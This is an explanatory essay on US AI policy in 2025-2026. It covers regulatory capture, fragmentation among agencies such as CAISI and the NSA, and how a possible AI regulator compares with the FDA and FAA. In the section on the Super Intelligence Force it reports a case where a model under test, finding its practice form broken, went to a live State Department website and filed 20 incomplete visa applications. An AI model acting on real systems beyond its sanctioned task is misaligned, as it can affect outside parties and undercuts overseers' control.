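The article is good evidence that the fellows had access, and it raises a fair question about disclosure, but it is weak evidence that they changed policy. White House staff wrote the executive order, and none of the fellowships the article describes was in the White House. A fellow at Homeland Security could have suggested an edit during clearance, but the article reports no such edit. The fellows had the most access in Congress, which never passed the licensing scheme that critics feared.

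Ben Buchanan, who came from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is a better candidate for influence on the White House. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Matheny, then a White House official, brought Buchanan in to work on AI policy. Matheny had founded CSET, which got $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. Buchanan became an important figure in Biden's chip export controls, which Anthropic later urged Trump to keep.

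Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the federal government reimbursed it every month, so the donor was not paying for his time in the White House. Buchanan told the *Examiner* that he followed all ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. The *Examiner* itself notes that donors often support people who already agree with them. Matheny may have hired Buchanan because he knew and trusted him.

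Open Philanthropy's money could still have mattered by giving Buchanan a platform and an employer through which Matheny knew his work. Matheny seems to have understood this sort of influence. In a 2017 speech quoted by Fox News, he told effective altruists, whose movement tries to do the most good with its money and careers, that even "fairly junior positions" in government could "wield incredible influence". The speech is evidence of what he intended, but to show that the strategy worked, someone would have to find a decision that went differently because of a person placed in government this way.

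### What became of the duty

In January 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said her department was preparing to use the Defense Production Act to make companies report on their models and safety tests through a survey, according to Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). That September, Commerce proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports. Trump revoked Biden's order before the department had finished the rule, and signed a replacement order three days later.

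Whatever RAND contributed to the duty therefore ended with the order. Anyone claiming that an outsider had influence should say how far it reached, because an outsider can change an order without changing what companies do. This order gave the government a right to information about large training runs but no power to stop them.

Some technology investors disliked Biden's executive order on AI, and Trump revoked it in January 2025. Critics of industry could make the common inference that the investors caused the revocation. But the Republican Party had promised to repeal the order in its July 2024 platform, so Trump had reason to revoke it even if no investor called him. An investigator would have to start with who got the promise into the platform.

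### What counts as regulatory capture

People often use the term "regulatory capture" when they think an interest group has shaped policy to serve itself. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets two conditions for capture. The policy must go against the public interest, and it must result from industry influence on policymakers through particular mechanisms. This definition excludes bad policies that officials devised by themselves and good policies that companies lobbied for.

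In the classic account of capture, which the economist George Stigler gave in 1971, established firms welcome strict rules because the rules keep competitors out. Many people who accuse AI companies of capture have this in mind. Wei and colleagues also count it as capture when firms get rules weakened, delayed or dropped.

They interviewed AI policy experts in January and February 2024, in 17 sessions of 40 to 60 minutes. The experts came from government, research organisations and civil society. The researchers contacted nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. The experts named these mechanisms most often:

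| Mechanism | What companies do | Interviews that raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer officials towards some problems, goals or measures and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby, hold private meetings and speak at hearings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund or promote researchers who may then influence officials | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold information or share it selectively | 9 |

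Most of the experts worried more about weak or absent regulation than about rules that shut out competitors. Companies using AI policy to affect competition came up in only three interviews. One expert thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run could cost a billion dollars.

Most of the experts also did not believe that American policy on general-purpose AI had been captured yet. The counts show which mechanisms the experts considered important after the interviewer had shown them a list, but not how often a mechanism changed a policy. RAND has a place in this dispute, and its ethics committee approved the study's protocol, though the study concentrates on companies.

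Wei and colleagues' first condition is difficult to apply because people disagree about the public interest. The experts gave 14 different goals for AI regulation, including innovation, competition and preventing harm. So two people could agree on every fact about who influenced Biden's order and still disagree about whether the result was capture.

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist on whose work Wei and colleagues partly base their definition, warns that a rule can benefit an interest group that has not captured the regulator. For example, a drug regulator might approve the first medicine for a disease faster than the third because patients have no other treatment. The first company profits, but it may not have influenced anyone. To conclude that capture occurred, Carpenter wants evidence that policy moved away from a stated account of the public interest, and that the group's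 deliberate actions were effective enough to have plausibly caused much of that shift.

### One standard for companies and donors

Under Wei and colleagues' definition, only industry can capture a regulator, so a foundation could not, whatever it did. Other definitions are wider. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who describes capture as the process by which "special interests" affect state intervention. *Brainrot* (2026) likewise includes "other special interest groups" besides the regulated industry. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that capture need not be corrupt, and that professions threatened by AI, such as law and medicine, could also try to steer an AI regulator. The wider definition is better for comparing companies with donors, because it doesn't rule out capture by donors before the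 evidence is examined.

The evidence that Microsoft or the Horizon fellows influenced policy is often of the same kind. One of Wei and colleagues' experts recalled that Schumer's top aide had gone to work for Microsoft, which then became the only company with two representatives at his first AI forum in September 2023. Politico found at least two Horizon fellows in photographs of a forum that month. Anyone who thinks Microsoft's extra seat proves capture should be equally worried about the fellows, and vice versa. Both facts show access to a meeting but not that a bill changed as a result.

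Paying for government staff raises similar questions whoever does it. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) describes how the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google with large AI investments, indirectly paid the salaries of OSTP staff. Wei and colleagues' experts expected staff with technical backgrounds to make the most extreme regulation less likely, while critics of Horizon expected its fellows to promote licences. Who pays a staff member is therefore a poor guide to the policy that person will favour.

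Critics of donor-funded think tanks can also find examples on the other side of the AI debate. *Jacobin*'s *The “Moderate” Think Tank Pushing Dems to Loosen AI Rules* (2026) reports that the board of the Searchlight Institute, which favours lighter AI regulation, includes a Democratic donor with a stake in Nvidia. The socialist magazine *Jacobin* and the conservative *Examiner* make much the same argument about a donor's investments.

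Outsiders other than safety groups also help draft policy. The Daily Herald reports that a technology-industry group led by Jacob Helberg helped draft the law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok or face a ban. Anyone who distrusts RAND's drafts because an outsider wrote them has the same reason to distrust the Helberg group's work.

The same questions give different answers in different cases:

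| Claim | Access to the people deciding | Evidence that the decision changed | Against the public interest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacks got the 2026 review window cut | Documented | Strong, since both texts are public | Disputed |
| RAND shaped the 2023 reporting duty | RAND confirms it gave advice | Fairly good on wording, weak on whether the duty would have existed | Disputed |
| Horizon fellows brought about AI licensing | Documented in Congress | None, since Congress passed no such law | No policy to judge |
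| Nvidia won permission to sell H200 chips to China | Documented | Moderate, since Nvidia lobbied for months but Trump already favoured chip sales | Disputed |
| Searchlight's Nvidia-linked donor got AI rules loosened | A seat on the think tank's board | None reported | No policy to judge |

The argument over licensing shows why the last column matters. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that licensing would entrench the leading companies because only some companies could cope with it. Open Philanthropy's spokesman replied that the rules would impose costs on those leaders and leave smaller developers alone. Either could be right, depending on where a law set its threshold. But Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had publicly opposed licensing in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners", which counts against the idea that the fellows were promoting licences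 on Anthropic's behalf.

A funder's motives don't show whether a policy serves the public. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic into philanthropy, and in 2025 he moved his stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity. That weakens the suspicion that he was funding AI policy to get richer. But a donor with no financial interest can still be wrong about what the public needs, and a company can profit from a rule that protects people. David Skaggs, a former chair of the board of the congressional ethics office, asked for full disclosure of who pays fellows. Congress could require that of both companies and foundations without deciding whose motives are better.

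### Safety claims as a defence against regulation

Cruz thought that talk of AI safety had produced too much regulation. In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue nearly the opposite about voluntary standards. Both could be right, since a safety argument could strengthen one measure and weaken another.

Wei and colleagues heard similar concerns from some of their experts, who thought that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (the company's own rules for managing dangerous models) and the voluntary commitments of 2023 had in effect set the agenda for regulation. The researchers added that self-regulation can often be beneficial. A company's tests may both reduce a danger and make legislators less willing to act, so showing that the tests are useful doesn't refute Yew and Judge's charge.

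Process tracing can also help test whether a company's safety programme led officials to drop or soften a binding rule. At a minimum, officials must have known about the programme before they changed the rule. Much stronger evidence would be a draft in which someone replaced a legal duty with a reference to the company's own standard, or a company memo that recommended the programme as a way to prevent a law.

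The White House accord of September 2026 will provide a test. If senators vote against mandatory audits next year and cite the accord, critics will probably say that the companies' promises stopped the law. The critics would have a good case if some of those senators had supported mandatory audits before the companies signed. Senators who had always opposed them may be citing the accord to justify a vote they would have cast anyway.

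## Responsibility split among many agencies

Someone who wants the US government to test frontier models for deception has to decide which agency to ask. CAISI tests models but cannot make a company do anything. The NSA decides which models fall under Trump's June 2026 order, but it considers only their hacking ability. A White House task force is studying AI risks more broadly, but it may end in February. Officials at any of the three could reasonably say that the job belongs to someone else.

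Fragmentation means that several agencies share responsibility for one subject. Problems can come from overlap, where two agencies have the same task, as when CAISI and the NSA both measure a model's ability to hack, or from gaps, where no agency has the task. For example, James Sanders of CNAS points out that the June order applies only to models a company plans to release, so companies might keep more of their models for internal use. Officials may also compete to lead work that everyone agrees is needed.

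Cutting overlap between agencies can leave some work undone. For example, if Congress closed CAISI because the NSA also tests models, it would save a little money, but there might be nobody left to test for dangers other than hacking.

The law professors Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi studied such arrangements in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012), a *Harvard Law Review* article. They doubted that merging agencies would solve the problem, and looked instead at how agencies that share a subject can work together. The simplest tool is a requirement that the lead agency consult another agency. This takes little effort, but the lead agency can ignore the advice. Congress can strengthen the requirement by making the lead agency answer the advice in writing, or even get the other agency's consent. Requiring consent gives the other agency a veto, which makes delay more likely.

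Agencies can also sign an agreement that divides the work. This doesn't require Congress, but courts will rarely enforce the agreement and new leaders may ignore it. Agencies can go further and make policy jointly, as in 2010, when the environmental and road-safety regulators issued a joint rule on cars' greenhouse gas emissions and fuel economy. The rule let manufacturers plan for one consistent set of standards. Writing a rule together takes a lot of staff time, and either agency can hold up the other. The president can also coordinate the agencies from the White House, which works quickly as long as his staff stay interested.

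Freeman and Rossi concluded that the benefits of coordination would often outweigh its drawbacks, partly because agencies can pool their expertise and still act as a check on one another. But they were writing mainly about agencies with legal powers to share. Even if CAISI and OSTP coordinated perfectly, they couldn't stop a company from releasing a model.

### What the Accountability Office counted

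The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reviewed five laws, six executive orders and three OMB guidance documents for its report *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It found 94 AI requirements for agencies that applied across the government or had government-wide effects, and that still had work due as of July 2025. These included 15 for OMB and nine for OSTP.

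Most of the 94 duties concern the government's own use of AI. Agencies must list their AI systems every year, appoint a chief AI officer, publish a strategy and follow rules on buying AI. GAO described these duties without assessing whether they overlapped, so the total does not measure wasteful duplication. It also shows little about who is responsible for addressing the dangers of frontier models.

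GAO listed ten bodies that oversee or advise on federal AI work:

| Body | Established | Main role |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Science and Technology Policy | 1976 | Advises the president and coordinates research |
| National Science and Technology Council | 1993 | Brings the president, cabinet secretaries and agency heads together on science policy |
| Subcommittee on Machine Learning and AI | 2016 | Carries out the work of the Select Committee on AI |
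| Select Committee on AI | 2018 | Advises the White House on priorities for AI research |
| Committee on Science and Technology Enterprise | 2018 | Coordinates science programmes across agencies |
| AI research and development working group | 2018 | Coordinates AI research across 32 agencies |
| AI Center of Excellence, General Services Administration | 2019 | Advises agencies on buying and using AI |
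| National AI Initiative Office | 2021 | Acts as a point of contact on federal AI work |
| National AI Advisory Committee | 2022 | Gives the president outside experts' advice on AI |
| President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology | Re-established in 2025 | Gives the president outside experts' advice on science and technology |

At least four of these bodies coordinate research, so they appear to overlap a good deal. Only the working group's listed responsibilities expressly include the safety and security of AI systems, and it deals mainly with research spending. The list is an incomplete guide to the government's AI safety experts because it omits CAISI, the office that had tested the most models. CAISI is probably missing because it tests companies' models and does not oversee other agencies.

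Having so many coordinators has not ensured that agencies carry out their AI duties. In December 2023 GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies about those duties. By July 2025 three agencies had implemented a total of four recommendations. OMB and OSTP, the two offices that might be expected to press the others to comply, declined to meet with GAO for the 2025 review, although OSTP sent written comments.

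### The June order, task by task

Trump's order on frontier models gave out new work without using most of those bodies. Its main tasks were these:

| Task | In charge | Must be consulted or involved | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen the cyber defences of civilian agencies | Homeland Security, through CISA | OMB, the national security adviser, the National Cyber Director | 2 July |
| Set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities | Treasury | The National Cyber Director, the NSA, CISA | 2 July |
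| Look for grant money for AI tools that detect vulnerabilities | OMB | The National Cyber Director, CISA | 2 July |
| Expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists | Office of Personnel Management | Nobody named | 1 August |
| Build a classified test of models' hacking skills, and design the voluntary framework | Treasury, the NSA and CISA jointly | The chief of staff (through the National Cyber Director), the president's science adviser, Commerce (through the head of NIST) | 1 August |
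| Decide when a model counts as "covered" | The director of the NSA | The National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA, others in the Defense Department | No separate date |

The clearinghouse is meant to keep organisations from scanning the same software without telling one another, and to decide which flaws to fix first. CSIS attributes the Treasury's leading role to concern about the banks and Scott Bessent's own efforts. It criticises the order for giving only a consulting role to the Defense and Homeland Security departments, which have much of the government's cyber expertise. This criticism is fair for the clearinghouse but not for the testing programme, which the NSA and CISA lead jointly with the Treasury.

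Daniel Remler, a colleague of Sanders's at CNAS, calls the joint leadership a "three-headed hydra" and expects continual friction. He thinks the White House chief of staff should keep coordinating the agencies. Having three leaders did not stop the agencies from finishing the framework in August, roughly on time, but the framework is secret, so they may have unsettled differences that outsiders can't see.

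The order also does not specify what happens if the NSA thinks a model is covered and its developer disagrees. Since the framework is voluntary, the developer can presumably withdraw. Setting the threshold is also difficult. If the NSA keeps it fixed, more and more models will exceed it as the technology improves, and testers may not keep up. If the NSA raises it to follow the best models, it will stop checking models that it would have considered dangerous a year earlier.

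*NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that by late August the agency's deputy director had said it wanted access to "all" AI models, though he did not say which companies were taking part. A separate national security memorandum directed the security agencies to create another partnership with frontier companies by October, to share threat intelligence and jointly test models by attacking them. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) describes that partnership alongside the June order. A developer could therefore be asked for access under its agreement with CAISI, the June framework and the memorandum.

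### CAISI or the NSA

The June order does not mention CAISI. Commerce, its parent department, has a say in the test and the framework but not in which models are covered. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports, citing unnamed people, that about a week after Trump signed, the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order. The unnamed people also said some officials were upset because the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman replied that the policy was a "whole-of-government effort" and that the administration was working closely together.

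There is a reasonable case for putting the NSA in charge. The agency breaks into foreign computer systems and defends American ones, so it should have a better idea than a standards institute of which hacking skills are dangerous. Some of what it knows is secret. Keeping the test secret also prevents adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect, a point Hickok (2026) concedes in the otherwise critical *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*. And developers can't easily train a model to do well on a test they have never seen.

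Hickok objects that the order requires no unclassified report to Congress and gives GAO no part in checking the programme. Small companies and outside researchers won't know where the threshold is or whether officials apply it consistently. Even a developer's own engineers may not find out how their model did if they lack security clearance. Sanders points out that evaluators often keep their test questions secret but still publish their methods and results, so protecting the questions does not require classifying everything else.

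Remler adds that allied countries may be less willing to adopt American AI if an intelligence agency is at the centre of the vetting. He cannot see why CAISI, given its experience, was not at least a joint leader.

The NSA's expertise is a good reason to involve it, but a much weaker reason to leave CAISI out. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allowed tests in classified settings. It adds that evaluators from other agencies could take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security. The NSA could presumably have contributed its secret knowledge that way.

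Having both agencies run tests also has some value. Suppose each agency's tests would miss a dangerous ability 20 percent of the time (an invented figure). If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it only 4 percent of the time. If they use the same test, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the second agency will add almost nothing. Overlap is therefore most useful when the agencies test in different ways and compare their results, though it also takes up developers' time.

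OpenAI has pressed the administration to preserve CAISI, perhaps because it values testers it has worked with for years. It may also prefer CAISI because the agency can't delay a release. Analysts told the newspaper that developers might worry about security officials who could. OpenAI could be right about CAISI's value whichever motive it has.

CAISI's independence is also in doubt because its staff now reportedly answer informally to the White House. Critics fear officials could alter or mute its findings to suit the technology industry, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Others think being closer to Trump could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, but more prominence would be of limited use to outsiders if the center still published nothing.

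Which agency runs the tests may matter less than whether anyone has to act on the results. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes how the Commerce Department used export controls in mid-2026 to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. CAISI had apparently run tests only days earlier, but its results seem to have had little influence. The article attributes the decision to a struggle among Sacks, Bessent, Susie Wiles and several business leaders, with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick playing a smaller part. An NSA report probably wouldn't have had much more influence. The American AI Security Act would address this more directly by generally requiring developers to carry out the testers' recommendations.

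### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump's next attempt at coordination was the Super Intelligence Force, which he announced on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its members include Vice President Vance, Pete Hegseth, Bessent and Wiles, and Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. None of its four leaders comes from Commerce.

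The Force divided up its work at its first formal meeting, on 15 October. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* lists the groups and the people in charge:

| Group | Led by | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and response | Emil Michael, the Defense Department's technology chief | A system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and similar problems |
| Critical infrastructure | Scott Kupor, head of the Office of Personnel Management | Risks to essential services |
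| Law enforcement and responsibility | Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Coordination among the FTC, the Justice Department and other agencies |
| White House accord | Clayton and Cairncross | Carrying out the companies' September promises |
| Risk study | Sacks | A report by the president's council of science advisers |

Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the science advisers will study cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The June order left out biological weapons and loss of control, and the study could begin to fill those gaps. But Sacks, who will lead the study, fought the order in May.

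The Force adopted its charter at the same meeting, which started its 120 days, so its own report is due around 12 February 2027. The report is supposed to cover risks, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of excessive regulation. The charter also raises the question of whether companies should have a legal duty to report security breaches, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. However, officials expect to leave the industry mainly responsible for managing risks, and the first meeting did not cover any new laws or rules. Trump could extend the Force beyond February or move its functions to an agency.

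Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the Force will consult consumers, religious organisations, public interest groups and companies. This gives advocates another way to influence policy, though the Force does not have to follow their advice. Two House Democrats have doubts about the effort. Lori Trahan said it lacked a durable strategy with authority from Congress, and Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or just good publicity.

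In the Force's first case, Anthropic disclosed in October that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form failed to load, so the model found the real one. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) notes that the department processed none of the applications and that Anthropic reported the episode itself. The Force's leaders still warned companies that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

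The day after the first meeting, NIST, the NSA and CISA jointly published practices for handling incidents while a company trains its models. This is close to the joint policymaking that Freeman and Rossi described, although the practices are voluntary. It also shows that NIST, which houses CAISI, can work with the NSA even if their supporters in the White House are at odds.

On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force, partly to keep its divisions and local prosecutors from pursuing conflicting AI cases. The task force will be the department's main contact with the Force, according to MeriTalk's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force*. Prosecutors may have to notify it before they open an investigation or bring charges, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. That should prevent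 some confusion, but it also gives senior officials an early chance to discourage a case they dislike.

Close coordination could also make companies less candid. Ferguson's commission is investigating several leading AI companies for possibly unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), and he is a vice chair of the Force. A company that promptly warns Michael about a rogue model might be giving evidence to Ferguson. Officials could reduce this worry by promising some leniency to companies that report early, but they would then have to decide how much misconduct to forgive.

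### Does fragmentation block safety proposals?

Critics of splitting responsibility among agencies say that each additional agency can object to a proposal, yet none is to blame if nothing happens. Defenders reply that advocates turned away by one agency can try another, and that work can continue elsewhere when an office loses favour.

Recent events support the reply quite strongly. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic when the company warned the government about Mythos, but the Treasury listened. CAISI lost its ability to speak publicly in June but kept testing models. Four months later, its parent institute helped publish the incident practices. The FTC opened its investigation while the White House was rejecting new regulation.

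Splitting responsibility among agencies also caused less of the trouble than one might expect. One adviser's phone call delayed the June order, and the three agencies that shared responsibility for the framework finished it in about 60 days. CAISI stopped publishing because White House officials told it to, and they could have done that just as easily if it had been the only agency working on AI.

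But these agencies all answer to the same president. Since February 2025 even the FTC has had to clear its significant rules with the White House. Ferguson says that companies use safety fears to lobby for regulations that would keep out competitors. Advocates can get around a hostile office more easily than a hostile president. They can also go to Congress, which is more independent, and whose members began asking in August why CAISI had stopped publishing. Opponents of regulation can lobby the same agencies and members of Congress, usually with more money and better connections.

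Work may also change when it moves to another agency. When the NSA became central to testing, the programme concentrated on hacking and its results became secret. A more powerful agency was now involved, but people who cared mainly about biological weapons or deception lost much of what they wanted from the testing.

Having many agencies probably helps a proposal that one of them can carry out alone, such as publishing guidance or adding a question to a voluntary test. It is more of a hindrance when a measure needs one agency to test a model, another to judge the danger and a third to stop the release, since each can wait for the others. Someone who wants tests for deception could therefore ask CAISI to add them now, under its existing agreements and with the developers' consent. Requiring somebody to act on the results is a separate request, probably to Congress.

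## New AI agencies compared with established regulators

CAISI could add a test for deception within weeks if developers agreed, because it would not have to draft a rule, take public comments or defend the change in court. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may take years to require a new safety test for medicines, but once the requirement is in force, no drug company can skip the test. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, has similar power over manufacturers. People who propose an AI regulator often have one of these two agencies in mind.

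### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, two days after Biden signed his main order on AI. It put the institute inside NIST, which has set measurement standards since 1901 but mostly doesn't regulate companies. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before release. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. According to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*, the center studies what it calls "demonstrable risks", such as a model helping hostile groups make chemical or biological weapons.

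After the center was renamed, it kept testing models and doing research as it had under Biden, two people familiar with it told Transformer in July 2026. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on alignment, the effort to make models do what their developers intend.

The center's leadership has been much less stable. In April 2026 the White House removed the center's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. It had realised that he used to work for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His successor, Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, left after three months. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST and a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, then became acting director.

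Burns's removal illustrates a problem for any new AI agency. Most people who have built frontier models did so at the companies the agency would test, so a ban on hiring them would exclude much of the expertise along with the conflicts of interest. In this case, though, the White House seems to have objected to one company in particular, since Christiano did not lose his job over his years at OpenAI.

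It is also unclear how much control Commerce still has over the center. According to a report relayed by Reuters, a senior Commerce official said that around April Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios of OSTP and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to co-manage it. A White House official, however, blamed coordination problems with Commerce for the decision to move the center's senior staff.

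Congress gave CAISI $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer counts about $15 million for 2026 because the center also got a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a government technology fund. The different totals explain why Associated Press puts the budget of the center's British counterpart at eight times CAISI's, while Transformer puts it at almost six times. Both ratios imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

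Representative Jay Obernolte's bill to write CAISI into law would authorise $20 million a year. He thinks the center will eventually need about $100 million, but House rules stop the bill from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. Kratsios told him at a July hearing that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources".

Kratsios also said that the specialists the center needs could easily earn more in industry, so he wants people to come to government for "tours of duty". According to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, federal pay scales top out at around $250,000, a fraction of what even a median AI specialist can earn at a company. If each employee cost a hypothetical $300,000 including overheads, $15 million would pay for 50 people and leave nothing for computing.

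### What the older agencies can do

The figures for the FDA and FAA in this table are approximate.

| | CAISI | FDA | FAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding statute | None; a House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 | Food and drug laws of 1906 and 1938 | Federal Aviation Act of 1958 |
| Power to compel data | None | Companies must submit trial results to get a medicine approved, and inspectors can enter factories | Manufacturers must show that a design meets the safety rules |
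| Power to block a product | None | Companies may not sell a new medicine without approval | Airlines may not fly an uncertified aircraft, and the FAA can ground a certified one |
| Staff | Less than a third of its British counterpart's | Close to 20,000 before cuts in 2025 | About 45,000, mostly outside certification |
| Yearly budget | $10 million, or $15 million with the loan | About $7 billion | More than $20 billion |
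| Source of test evidence | Its own tests, on models that developers choose to provide before release | Trials that companies run and pay for | Tests by manufacturers, whose own employees check some of the results for the FAA |
| Court review | Little to review, because it makes no binding decisions | Companies can appeal a refusal, and others can challenge rules | Companies and others can challenge orders and rules |
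| Settled outside groups | A consortium that began in 2024 with more than 200 members | Drug makers, patients' groups, doctors and standing panels of experts | Manufacturers, airlines, pilots' unions and crash victims' families |

The totals make the gap look larger than it is, because the FDA also regulates food and tobacco and the FAA runs air traffic control. But even a small office within either agency could use legal powers that CAISI doesn't have.

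CAISI looks stronger than the other two in one respect, because its staff run tests themselves. The FDA mostly examines evidence that companies produce. It can rely on them for this because a company that submits poor evidence can't sell its medicine. But a developer that gives CAISI a poor explanation of its model, or no model at all, can release the model anyway.

The older agencies also have to handle advice in ways that leave a record. Anyone can petition the FDA to change a rule, and the agency has to respond, although it often replies at first only that it needs more time. It may then consult a panel of outside experts, publish a draft and take comments. A company or patients' group that dislikes the result can go to court. This process makes it hard for advisers or opponents to get a measure adopted or dropped privately.

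CAISI has no comparable procedure for outside advice about its tests. A researcher can persuade one of its scientists to try a new test, and neither has to explain the decision to anyone. A White House official can get the test dropped just as informally. In May, Commerce removed the center's announcement of its new testing agreements without explanation. A person familiar with the matter told Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) that the center had been instructed to take the announcement down while the White House worked out its order.

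The FDA did not start with all its present powers either. Under the 1906 law, officials could act against adulterated or mislabelled medicines only after companies had begun to sell them. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, and the following year Congress passed a law requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new medicine. They could start selling it after 60 days unless the agency objected.

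The American AI Security Act would set a similar default, letting a developer deploy a model if the government misses its deadline. The FDA's experience suggests that much then depends on the individual reviewer. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a new FDA reviewer, received an application to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. She repeatedly told the company that its evidence was incomplete, which restarted the FDA's 60-day deadline each time. Meanwhile, doctors in Europe discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress changed the default, requiring companies to wait for FDA approval before selling a drug.

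Kelsey was new to the agency, but she had medical and pharmacological training, and the law allowed her to refuse a drug application. A CAISI scientist might be just as capable and stubborn, but AI developers don't submit applications that CAISI could refuse.

### "Just like an FDA drug"

Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, said on Fox Business in early May 2026 that companies should not release an AI model until it had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", as quoted in Tech Jack Solutions' *AI Regulation News Today*. Raw Story's *Top White House official forced to clean up mess* reports that the remark caused nearly a day of anxiety in the technology industry.

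The White House withdrew the comparison almost at once. On the night of 6 May, its chief of staff, Susie Wiles, wrote on X that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers", according to Bloomberg Government's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won’t Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026). The next day, an unnamed senior official said Hassett's words were "taken out of context a little bit" and that the White House wanted "partnership" with companies, not "government regulation", according to Simple News Channel's *White House distances itself from tighter AI regulation* (2026). PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026) reports that in July Sriram Krishnan, the departing White House AI adviser, still ruled out formal licensing.

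Hassett's proposal would have needed a new law. Nobody may sell a new medicine until the FDA approves it, but no federal statute sets a similar rule for releasing AI models. The voluntary order that Trump signed in June was therefore about as far as the White House could easily go without Congress.

It is also unclear what "proven safe" would mean for a general-purpose model. The FDA approves a medicine for a particular use, such as treating one kind of cancer, after trials measure its benefits and harms in patients. It accepts severe side effects if the disease is serious enough. A frontier model may write software, answer medical questions and run a company's accounts. A regulator would have to decide which of these uses to test and how much harm to accept in each.

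Methods for testing AI agents are also immature. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that there is no standard way to test how safely they act, even on a task as simple as booking a flight. Earlier tests checked whether the agent had made the right booking, so they could miss a serious mistake along the way. In a hypothetical case, the agent might buy and cancel three other tickets first.

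Medicines also change less than models do. Rules set out which changes to an approved medicine need fresh approval. Developers update models all the time, and one of David Sacks's objections to the May order was that it might cover small updates. An AI regulator would need a similar rule, but nobody has yet found a reliable way to predict from an update's size how much it will change a model's behaviour.

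Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, points to another difference. The FDA is a civilian agency that Congress created. It takes public comments on its rules, people can challenge its decisions in court, and it publishes its evaluations. The May draft gave much of the testing to the NSA, which normally keeps its work secret. Görgen concludes that the plan resembled the FDA very little. He is largely right, though he somewhat idealises the FDA, which keeps much company data confidential. The Associated Press reported in *FDA's new playbook* (2026) that the agency was making many media announcements but few rules.

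A founding statute does not protect an agency's leaders either. On 12 May, six days after Wiles's post, Trump confirmed that the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, was resigning, and said he had been having "some difficulty" there, according to BioWorld. Drug companies still needed the FDA's approval, because the law gives that power to the agency, whoever leads it.

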